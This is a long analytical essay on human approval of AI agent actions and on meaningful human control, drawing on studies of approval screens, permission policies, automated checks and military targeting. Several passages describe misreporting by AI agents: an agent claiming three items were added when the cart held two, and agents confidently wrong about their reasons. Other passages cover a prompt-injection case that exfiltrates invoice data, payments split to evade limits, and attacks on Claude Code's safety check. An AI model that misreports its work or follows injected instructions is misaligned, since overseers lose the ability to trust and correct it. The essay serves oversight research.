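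Approving prompts without reading them can be reasonable. Suppose reading a prompt properly takes a programmer 15 seconds, which costs 25 cents of her time. Suppose also that one prompt in 10,000 would cause $1,000 of damage if approved, and that she would catch half of these by reading. Reading then saves an average of 5 cents per prompt ($1,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/2), so she is better off not reading. If the damage were $1 million, reading would save an average of $50 per prompt, and she should read every one.

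The calculation works only if she bears the loss and has independent evidence that the system is reliable. Cigna's doctors didn't meet the first condition, because a mistake cost them nothing and could cost the patient hundreds of dollars. The second can go unmet without anyone noticing. If the company trusts the agent because the controller reviews its payments, and the controller approves those payments because the company trusts the agent, nobody has checked the payments or the agent. An officer who approves targets selected by a machine can end up in the same position, with other people's lives at stake.

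A log alone can't distinguish these causes. Planting an obviously bad request shows whether people catch it, but someone who misses it may not have read or understood it. Asking her immediately afterwards what she approved would help. If she can't describe it at all, she probably didn't read it, and if she repeats the words but gets the consequences wrong, she didn't understand it. To test for reasonable trust, a researcher could tell some approvers that the system has become less reliable, or raise the stakes. People whose trust was reasonable would start checking more, whereas people who click from habit might not.

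Refusals by Anthropic's testers fell from 17% to 5% within one session. The testers can't have forgotten in that time what a dangerous command looks like, so they must have been reading less, either because they were tired or because dozens of harmless prompts had led them to expect another. The low starting rate is harder to explain. Some testers may not have recognized the danger, and others may have decided that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. The evidence is clearer for the causal-inference specialists, who discussed their choices with the agent and remembered them accurately afterwards. Most of them had evidently paid attention and still sided with the agent.

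## Can approvers be helped to understand what they approve?

An approver who reads every request carefully will still miss a danger that the request doesn't show. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an AI agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Instructions that an attacker hid in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user allows the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains the invoice details the user wanted to withhold.

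Payments can add up in the same way. The company in the wire-transfer example requires two approvals for payments above 100,000 dollars. An agent could stay below that limit by asking the controller to approve 25 payments of 96,000 dollars over several months, to accounts that one person secretly controls. She might compare each payment with an invoice and find nothing wrong. By the end she would have released 2.4 million dollars to one person, although nobody decided to do that.

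### An experiment with four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues designed a screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that shows what a pending action would do in combination with the steps before it. Software records what the agent does, without relying on the agent's own description, and tracks which files the agent made from which others. The screen shows the user's original instruction word for word, the exact pending action, and the combined effect, for example that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The user can open the records behind this description of the effect. The screen doesn't show whether the action breaks the instruction, so the user has to judge that.

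In an experiment published in November 2026, 80 unpaid volunteers each decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the original instruction and a full chronological log of earlier steps. The fourth, the ledger, contained the same facts as the log but connected them.

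| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Showing them the exact details instead of a description cut harmful approvals by about 12 percentage points, which supports building the display from the action itself.

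The benefit of connecting the facts is less certain. Volunteers approved 29 of 120 harmful requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After statistical adjustment, the ledger reduced harmful approvals by an estimated 7.9 points, but the 95% credible interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The adjusted gain in comprehension was 5.1 points, and its interval also included zero. The evidence for faster decisions with the ledger was a little firmer, with an estimated saving of 5.4 seconds and an interval from 0.1 to 11.0. The researchers did not preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory.

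The ledger didn't help with violations that depended on several linked steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such violations with either screen. They also refused 14% of harmless requests, which would matter a lot at work, where harmful requests are much rarer than in the experiment. If one request in 100 were harmful and people behaved as the volunteers did, they would refuse about 1,400 harmless requests out of 10,000 to stop 76 harmful ones. More likely, they would stop expecting harmful requests and refuse fewer requests of both kinds.

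A clearer screen can also make people too confident. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned a web-browsing agent's display to list the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they felt surer that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate gain in accuracy.

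### Fewer requests, or one request for the whole plan

If people stop reading because they get too many requests, an obvious remedy is to ask less often. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends letting agents read data freely and keeping the strictest approvals for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. It also allows a reviewer to approve a routine operation once for all future cases, but only for a specific command or resource. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) proposes that one approval cover every step within its scope, and that the agent ask again only when it needs more access.

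Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether fewer requests lead to better decisions. The 113 participants, who had no software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI model had picked out, including all seven that went beyond the task. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

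The group that decided on everything blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions. The group given ten weightier requests blocked 53.9%, and the group that could set its own rules blocked about 40%. This last group mostly avoided making rules, choosing "ask" 114 times out of 140, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions the agent asked about. All three groups reported a similarly high sense of control.

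Cutting the number of requests therefore didn't make people more careful with those that remained. But 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone, so the study can't show whether asking less often would help someone who gets hundreds. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since a participant who let the agent buy 12 dollars of travel insurance might have wanted it.

Another way to ask less often is to have the user approve a plan for the whole task. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, which suggests they read plans more carefully. But users may still miss a plan's faults. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, three of which came with flawed plans. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed one. Letting people edit the plans slightly improved one flawed plan but made all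 three good ones worse.

An agent can also carry out a good plan badly. In one task the plan was sound, but the agent often chose a trip that didn't match the instructions. It got the right result about 5% of the time when working alone and about 23% when people could step in as it worked. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study of 17 software developers, many participants nonetheless treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done. The coding agent Devin asks users to approve the plan and then the finished code, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The second approval works for code because a user can review it before using it, but it would come too late for a payment.

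### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that better screens won't be enough because "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that using agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them.

Mitchell and colleagues start from a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She argued that the more work a machine takes over, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator must still step in when the machine fails, which tends to happen in the hardest cases. Mitchell and colleagues think AI agents make this worse because the user has her own task to finish while she supervises, and the agent produces plans, messages and results faster than she can read them. She gradually stops doing the work through which she learned to recognize mistakes.

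They also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies often train and evaluate agents using signals such as whether users approve. A tired user is more likely to approve a confident, easy summary, so training may reward the agent for writing such summaries. The next user then sees less that would make her stop and think. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as approval is treated as a sign of success.

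The evidence for lost skill is stronger than the evidence for the feedback loop. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* followed endoscopists who had begun to use AI routinely. In examinations done without AI, the share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterward. Something else may also have changed between the two periods. For AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on interviews and users' own accounts. One developer in the interview study said that changing a font size took a long time because the agent had written the code. They predict the feedback loop, plausibly, but have not yet observed it.

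Fatigue and lost skill need different remedies. The decline that Anthropic saw within a session might go away after a rest, but an endoscopist who is out of practice needs to examine patients without AI. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend both breaks and regular unassisted work. They also want employers to rotate people between tasks, choose approvers who know the subject and don't benefit from approving, and drop targets that punish careful checking. The health insurer's rule that employees stay within 1% of an algorithm's prediction is an extreme example of such a target.

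Critics might reply that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorize a series of actions as it works. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn. They argue more convincingly that better tools may not solve the problem, because an approver at the end of a long shift may not open even an excellent explanation.

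### Asking approvers to stop, think and explain

Clinicians use a simple method called teach-back to check whether a patient has understood. The clinician explains something, asks the patient to repeat it in her own words, corrects any mistakes, and checks again. Seely, Higgs and Nigh (2022), in *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, recommend that the clinician begin by saying that the aim is to check how well the clinician explained it, so that the patient doesn't feel tested.

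Their review reports that teach-back improves what patients know, at least for a while. In one study of heart-failure patients, the gains faded after the patients left hospital. The effect on health is less clear. Two heart-failure studies found no link between teach-back and fewer readmissions, while a combined analysis of several trials of discharge instructions found 45% fewer readmissions within 30 days, but with a high risk of bias.

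Clinicians also use teach-back less than they think. In one study, trainee doctors believed they used it 60% of the time but used it only 2.5% of the time. Training raised their actual use to 53%. Research staff similarly overestimate how often they confirm understanding. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88% of them said they confirmed that participants understood, mostly by asking whether participants had any questions. An earlier analysis of 82 recorded consent discussions found no such confirmation in nearly 83% of them.

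The bank could ask the controller to type what a payment is for before she signs. If she wrote "quarterly tax" for the deposit on a building, anyone who compared her answer with the contract would see the mistake. But a person or a program would have to make that comparison, whereas a clinician hears a wrong answer at once. The controller might also copy the agent's note, which would show only that she had read it. If she had to explain every small invoice, she would soon start using a stock phrase, so the question is better kept for large payments.

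A forced pause requires less of the approver. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests notifying the user of medium-risk actions and letting them go ahead unless she cancels within about 30 seconds. This gives her a chance to notice a mistake but no particular reason to look for one. In the ledger experiment, people took longest with the full log and still approved more harmful requests than people using the ledger, so extra time alone does not guarantee a better decision.

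A pause probably works better if the approver has to think during it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having the approver record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that such designs reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than ordinary explanations did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, which gives companies that sell agents a reason to leave them out.

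### Drills, signing times and refusals

A company can plant mistakes to find out whether its approvers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors "canaries", and suggest that an approver who misses one take a break, switch tasks or get more training. The study with 1,053 testers used this technique once on each person. Regular drills could also keep approvers alert by making bad requests less rare. If one real request in 10,000 is harmful and the company plants one in every 200, an approver sees about 50 times as many bad requests as before.

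A signature on a fake transfer in a drill is still valid, so the company must make sure that the bank can't act on it, for instance by having the bank list the drill's one-time number as already used. It also takes many drills to estimate how often one person catches fakes. If the controller catches eight out of ten, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Drills test only for the mistakes that someone thought to plant, so approvers who get good at noticing fake account numbers may still fail to notice that 25 ordinary payments belong together.

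Signing times and refusal rates are easier to collect but harder to interpret. A company can look for near-instant approvals and also track trends. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, whether people spend longer on more complex requests, and whether they still ask for more information when the stakes rise.

A falling refusal rate might mean that the approver is tired or that the agent has improved, and drills can help show which. Neither signing times nor refusal rates show what the approver understood.

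Approvers will also change their behaviour once they know what their employer measures. They will wait eleven seconds if the company questions everyone who signs within ten, and they can refuse a few harmless requests if it expects a 3% refusal rate. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and warn that an employer could use the same data to judge and discipline staff. Results from drills are harder to fake, because the approver doesn't know which requests are planted.

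### When the approver could not judge the action anyway

All these remedies assume that the approver could recognize a bad request if she paid attention and had the right information, which isn't always true. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) cites GPQA, a test of doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Experts answer about 65% correctly, and the leading AI model about 94%.

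If the expert's and the model's mistakes were unrelated, only the model would be right on about 33% of the questions (0.94 × 0.35), and only the expert on about 4% (0.65 × 0.06). When exactly one of them was right, the model would be the one that was right about eight times out of nine. An expert who overruled the model whenever she disagreed would make the results much worse.

Exam questions exaggerate the problem somewhat, because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. A homeowner who can't rewire a house can still see whether the lights work, but she can't tell, however long she looks, whether the wiring will start a fire in ten years. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that this difficulty is much older than AI. People often hire an agent because they lack the skill to do the work, so they can never fully check it either.

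People use licences, reputations and second opinions to decide whether to trust human experts. An approver who doesn't understand a request can similarly pass it to someone qualified, have the agent try the action on a small scale first, or get an independent check. But some developers in the interview study trusted agents more when working in an area they didn't know.

Such an approver depends heavily on explanations, and the system requesting her approval usually writes them. In an early test by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent reported adding three items to a restaurant order, and the participant believed the report although the cart contained only two. In their later tests, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One of the interviewed developers estimated that an agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time but still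 sounded confident.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) therefore lists "an independent basis for judgment" among the things oversight needs. The software behind the ledger is meant to provide one by reading records of what the agent did and ignoring what the agent says about itself. In a separate test without human participants, it flagged 107 of 120 actions that broke the user's instructions.

A second AI can check more varied work. The forecasting company FutureSearch uses one to read records of its agents' work, and reports that it catches failures people would overlook when skimming. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) describes training specialized agents to find situations in which other AI systems fail.

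A second AI can miss the same problems as the first, especially if the same company trained both on similar data, and the same hidden instructions may fool both. The approver also has to trust the second AI. Hossain and colleagues admit that a confident but wrong summary from their software could mislead people, and they haven't tested whether people would notice the error.

But a person can test a checker even if she can't judge the case in front of her. She, or someone more expert, can give it a hundred tasks with known errors and count how many of the errors it finds. This test won't show how the checker handles errors that nobody has thought of.

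The person should then concentrate on what the checker doesn't know. The controller may not be able to tell whether an agent has valued a building correctly, but she knows whether the company wants it, and she may have heard that the seller is in trouble. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the cases in which the software lacks evidence and stating clearly what is missing. Reviewing those cases is a better use of the controller's time than confirming that two account numbers match, which software does more reliably.

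### Letting software decide the routine cases

Anthropic has made its automated check the default in Claude Code, so software now makes most of the decisions. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The test against human reviewers showed a large gain in safety for obviously dangerous commands. The check also did fairly well against attacks that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, built to find the check's weaknesses. It missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements. The ledger's software also worked as an automatic gate. Across two AI agents, it cut the number of attack runs in which a forbidden action went ahead from 110 to 13 out of 240, while the number of harmless tasks completed fell only from 214 to 206 out of 240.

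Automated checks are much less reliable when the danger isn't visible in the command. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares a new checker, Caper, with six existing systems. On one set of tests, the existing systems had harmful outcomes in 14.8% to 21.2% of cases. On another, where each dangerous task was paired with a safe one that had the same request and command, the range was 35.3% to 94.1%. Caper, which looks at what a command would trigger, had rates of 6.7% and 7.8%. A company that replaces its approvers should test the automated check on the kinds of harm it fears most.

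Software can judge whether an action is dangerous, but only the user can give her permission. When she switches on automated review, she agrees in advance to a whole class of actions, and unlike the shopper with a 150-dollar limit, she may not know the most she can lose. Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, and they object that many designs apply one policy to every user of a product, although users' needs differ. In Yan's results, 12 of the 34 people who decided on every action let the agent read their recent bank transactions and 22 refused, so one rule for everybody would have gone against the wishes of at least 12 of them.

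Users can regain some of this control by setting their own limits. Anthropic, for example, lets them list actions that the check must never approve. But most people in Yan's study avoided making firm rules when they had the chance, so many users may never write such a list.

Automating approvals takes little real consent away from a user who clicked "approve" without reading, but it takes a real choice away from someone who read every request. A company could sensibly let software clear small, reversible payments within limits the company has set, and keep human approvers for large or irreversible ones. The software should also add up related payments, so that nobody can avoid the limits by splitting a large transfer into small ones. The controller would then have time to telephone a supplier before releasing 2.4 million dollars, although Yan's results give no assurance that she would do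 so.

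## What does meaningful human control require of the person who approves?

A company can let software approve small payments and require its financial controller to approve large ones. Armies face a similar choice when software proposes targets, but the people targeted have not consented to anything, so theories of consent are little help in determining what the approving officer owes them. Diplomats and philosophers have discussed that question mostly under the term "meaningful human control".

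### From a weapons campaign to a general principle

Article 36, a British organization that works for legal limits on weapons, coined the phrase "meaningful human control". In March 2013, a UK minister told Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36 compared this promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence document. The document described a drone that searches for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, who authorizes the attack. The ministry thought it would be "only a small technical step" from there to letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and that this could be entirely legal.

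Article 36 called for meaningful human control over every individual attack, with at least three requirements:

- **Information.** The operator and the planners know what is in the target area, why the system has suggested this object, what the mission is for and what the weapon will do there.
- **Action.** A person takes a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the result.

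A click meets only the requirement that the person act. Article 36 (2016) stated in a later paper that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have substantive control.

The same paper explains why the organization cared about individual attacks. The laws of war require people to judge each attack, for example by asking whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. If a machine can go from target to target for days, a commander may start to treat the whole operation as one attack and judge it only at the start. The longer the machine runs and the larger the area it covers, the less she can foresee. A shopper who signs an open mandate has the same difficulty, though with less at stake.

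As the phrase "meaningful human control" spread, many people dropped the part about individual attacks. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warned that it had become unclear whether people were supposed to control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack.

Veluwenkamp (2022) notes in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that the phrase later spread beyond weapons. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) apply it to medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. In *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, Loi (2026) uses it as the basis of a standard for documenting the use of AI in ethics research.

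### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define meaningful human control precisely, starting from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. A process responds to reasons if it would have led her to act differently in enough of the situations where she had strong reason to.

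Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people act. They then set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control over the whole system, including the people who work with the machine:

1. **Tracking.** The system must be demonstrably and verifiably responsive to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices or layers of software separate a person from the effects.
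2. **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace what the system does to a proper moral understanding on the part of at least one person who designs or interacts with it. She must understand, or be in a position to understand, both what the system can do in the world and that others may legitimately hold its effects against her.

The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose an officer relies on software to find out whether children are present at a target. The software would have to report children if they were there and none if they were not, so one correct answer is not enough. The officer's reasons must also affect what happens, so that the attack stops if children are there.

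A system can give correct answers for a long time while relying on something irrelevant. In one experiment, image software learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

Neither condition requires anyone to approve each action. Some writers, such as Peter Asaro, think a person must decide shortly before every attack. Mark Roorda argues that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before launching the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can be in control from a distance, but doubt that existing procedures are enough. A general would have to judge whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could hack it and whether her staff could switch it off in time. She may be unable to judge these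 things even if a rule requires her to.

An approval checkpoint is therefore not necessary for meaningful control on this account. It isn't sufficient either, because an approver may press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

Meaningful control doesn't make an action right. A commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war, and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, meets both conditions for meaningful control, because the weapon does what she wants and she is to blame for what it does.

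### An approver who does not understand

If the controller's screen shows only an account number, and she mistakes the deposit on a building for a tax payment, she doesn't understand what her approval will do and isn't in a position to. So she cannot be the person the tracing condition requires.

If the screen names the seller and the controller merely skims it, she still meets the letter of the condition, because she was in a position to understand it. This fits the standard example of tracing, a drunk driver who can't control the car when it crashes but is responsible because she chose to drink. The controller likewise chose not to read. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want somebody who is able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes, and an approver who could read the requests but never does won't prevent them.

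Only one person has to meet the condition, so a system can still be under meaningful control when its approver is confused, provided that a designer or manager qualifies. However, that one person must understand both the system and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a case where nobody does, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could happen with payments if an agent's developers know that it doesn't check for changed bank details and assume that the approver will, while the controller accepts responsibility for the payments but assumes that the agent checks.

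An approver who accepts everything also weakens tracking, because a payment goes through whatever reasons the company has against it. In Anthropic's study, the automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. If the check reflects what users care about, and someone understands its limits and is accountable for it, replacing the approver with the check could increase meaningful human control. This follows from judging control by the whole system rather than by the number of people in it.

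The approver also has duties before the first request arrives. Van den Hoven argued in earlier work that a pilot should check whether the cockpit's systems will let him do what he ought to do, such as overriding an automatic manoeuvre that would cause a collision. If he could have checked and didn't, he may be responsible when the systems later stop him from doing it. If he could not have found the fault, the designers may be responsible, because they have a duty to make such checks possible.

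Before taking the job, a controller could similarly ask whether the screen will name the payee, how many requests she will get in an hour, and what happens to people who refuse requests. An employee who must agree with an algorithm to within 1% would learn from the answer to the last question that she can't do the job properly.

### An approver under threat

The controller whose daughter is in danger knows exactly what the transfer will do and that the company may blame her for it. She therefore satisfies the tracing condition, which does not require her to act freely.

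The paper does include coercive threats in a list of excuses from Fischer and Ravizza, alongside powerful drugs, phobias and brain injuries. In all these cases, the person's decisions supposedly don't respond well enough to moral reasons. Like Frankfurt's test for coercion, this explanation fits someone who panics. It doesn't fit a controller who calmly weighs the money against her daughter's safety, because she is responding very well to moral reasons, and her daughter's safety is one of them.

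Whether the payment system as a whole still tracks the right reasons depends on whose reasons count. The company has strong reasons not to send 2.4 million dollars to a criminal, but the system sends the money anyway. It now responds to the criminal instead of the company, since it would have sent one million if he had asked for that amount.

The theory therefore counts coercion as a failure of control if the company's reasons are the relevant ones and the extortionist's are not. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons are relevant, treating this as a further moral question. Their definition of tracking requires only that the reasons belong to human beings, and the extortionist is human. He also knows what a bank transfer does and that people will condemn him for it, so he might satisfy the tracing condition too, if threatening the approver counts as interacting with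 the system. Without a further rule, the payment could be under his meaningful human control.

A better answer may come from one of their examples, a case invented by the philosopher Bernard Williams. A captain tells Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, and will shoot them all if Jim refuses. Frances Kamm holds that responsibility lies with the captain, who created the choice. By the same reasoning, the man outside the school is responsible for the transfer. This blames the right person, but it doesn't give the company back control over the payment.

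Distinguishing causal control from normative control helps show what is missing. A person has causal control over an outcome if her actions affect it. She has normative control if the outcome depends on reasons that she is entitled to act on in her role. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly distinguish causal from rational control. *What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) applies much the same idea to art made with AI. Someone who chooses the final picture from a hundred generated ones may still not be its author if her own judgment and reasons didn't shape the work.

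The threatened controller has causal control because the payment can't happen without her. But she lacks normative control, because the company hired her to act on its reasons and the man's threat has stopped those reasons from affecting what she does.

Meaningful control therefore seems to need a separate condition of voluntariness: the approver must be entitled to make the decision and must not be approving because of an illegitimate threat. The theory's requirement that a system respond to "relevant" reasons may already cover this, but nothing in that wording would prompt an engineer to consider someone threatening the approver by telephone. A condition that mentions threats gives the engineer something to build, such as a duress code, which lets the system respond to the reasons the coercer is trying to hide from it, or a hold on the payment, which allows time for the system to receive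 them.

### Major Hering's question

Voluntary action is harder to define for soldiers, who can be punished for disobeying orders. In 1973, Harold Hering, a major in the US Air Force who was training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that an order to launch came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and said he had no need to know. Hering answered that he did, because he was a human being. The Air Force eventually discharged him.

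Two officers in a launch crew checked that an order was genuine by comparing the code in the message with codes locked in a safe beside them. A match showed that the order had come through the authorized channel. It did not show whether the president was sane or acting freely, because an order from a deranged president, or from one whose family was being held hostage, would carry the same code.

Hering was a relying party, who had to act on the president's approval, but the launch also required his own act. He and his partner would have had causal control over their missiles by turning their keys together. The Air Force had serious reasons for not wanting a launch to depend on what they thought of the order. If every crew first satisfied itself that the president was of sound mind, the United States could not count on being able to retaliate, and a major could overrule an elected president.

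The launch system was therefore meant to track the president's reasons. If the president has lost his mind, the system still tracks his reasons even though he can no longer respond to reasons, and perfect obedience by those below him makes this worse. A check should be added nearer the top. In 2018, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that, before the United States used nuclear weapons first, the defense secretary should certify that the order was valid and the attorney general that it was legal. Unlike a major in a bunker, those two could meet the president and ask questions.

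Hering's case also shows what voluntariness can reasonably mean in an army. An army is usually entitled to punish disobedience, so the threat of punishment alone doesn't make an officer's approval of a strike coerced. But the army may not punish her for refusing an unlawful order. Voluntariness therefore depends on whether she can refuse a strike that she has good grounds to think unlawful, and whether she knows enough to tell.

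### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* on an Israeli military system called Lavender. Six unnamed intelligence officers said that it rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 suspects. According to the officers, the army allowed its wide use after a sample check found it right about 90% of the time. One officer described himself as a "stamp of approval", and some said they had spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a bombing, mainly to make sure it was a man.

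The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law and the army's own rules.

The two accounts conflict over what Lavender does, but less over the 20 seconds, because the army described what its rules required and the officers described what they did. An insurer can likewise promise that doctors make its decisions while the doctors sign them in bulk. But the accounts of six anonymous officers can't show how common 20-second approvals were, or whether anyone reviewed the targets more carefully afterwards.

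If the officers are right, Lavender was wrong about roughly one in ten of the people it marked, or 3,700 out of 37,000. Checking that a target is male catches a mistake only when the system has marked a woman. It misses a man who shares a militant's name or now uses a militant's old telephone. The approvals would then have done almost nothing to make the strikes respond to the reason that mattered most, whether the person was a fighter.

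Commanders could still satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, even if no approver did. Those who knew the error rate and chose the procedure understood roughly what the system would do, and they could foresee that others would hold them responsible. Article 36's requirements are stricter, because the people who plan and carry out each attack must know why the system suggested that target. The stricter standard seems right for oversight, because identifying a responsible commander after an attack does not protect a man misidentified by his phone.

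### Too vague, or too convenient?

According to Liu and Xu, the United States has criticized meaningful human control as subjective and ambiguous. Article 36 answered in 2016 that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" control would be just as vague until states said what it consists of, and that "meaningful" only indicates that they need to do so. That was a fair answer at the start of a negotiation, but it becomes weaker the longer states fail to agree.

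Tracking and tracing make the idea more precise, but people can still disagree about which reasons are relevant and how reliably a system must respond to them. Some of this vagueness is unavoidable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a robot in a hospital should respond more to signs of distress than one in a shop, so no single threshold would suit both.

A more troubling criticism is that the phrase "meaningful human control" can legitimize systems that nobody controls. Ben Green argued in 2022 that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight that policies on government algorithms require. As a result, he argued, the policies give false reassurance and make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms. An army could similarly defend a targeting system by pointing to the officer who approves its targets, even if that officer has only 20 seconds to review each one.

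Defenders can reply that Article 36 introduced the phrase precisely to rule out such officers. A UN draft from July 2024 went some way towards this by counting weapons that need "only nominal human input" after activation as autonomous. Article 36 welcomed this as a way to close a loophole (*A36 comments on 26 July rolling text*, 2024).

The reply works only if somebody finds out whether the human input is nominal. Green proposes that agencies produce evidence that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. An army could run drills with planted false targets, as a company can with planted payments. Officers who reject almost none of the false targets are not controlling the system.

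Critics also object that focusing on the last approver hides the role of the designers who built the system and the commanders who decided how to use it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can accept most of this, because their tracing condition covers everyone from the programmer to the operator. But if one informed person anywhere is enough, an army can name a responsible general and leave the approvers with nothing useful to do. It would be better to require both somebody who answers for the system as a whole and approvers who can judge the particular strikes they are shown.

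### What the UN drafts ask of the human

States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), they asked a group of government experts in 2023 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". The Dutch chair revised the text repeatedly, and what it required of people changed considerably.

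Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* notes that the November 2024 version prohibited the use of weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The experts' *Rolling text* (2025) from December of the following year no longer contained that prohibition. It said instead that such judgement and control "is needed", and listed ways for states to ensure it:

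- A human assesses the legal obligations, especially regarding the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets.
- The people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The system can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.
- People can switch the weapon off in time, or it can disable itself.

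The draft's measures for states also included training operators, giving them understandable interfaces and reducing automation bias. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed the measures on training and interfaces because it regards users' functional understanding as a key part of meaningful human control. The December draft covers comprehension at some length but does not address whether the operator acts freely or under coercion.

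The draft didn't settle when a person has to exercise judgement. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair asked states whether control could be indirect, for instance exercised before the system selects its target. Asaro and Roorda disagree on this. A decision made in advance can go out of date. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), describes a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers and is purely civilian again before the strike. The ICRC therefore wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and to prohibit their use against people.

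States also argued about how well people must understand the weapon. An earlier version of the text had required its effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch objected to the deletion of this wording. A similar requirement had returned by the summer of 2026, but it was dropped in the final session.

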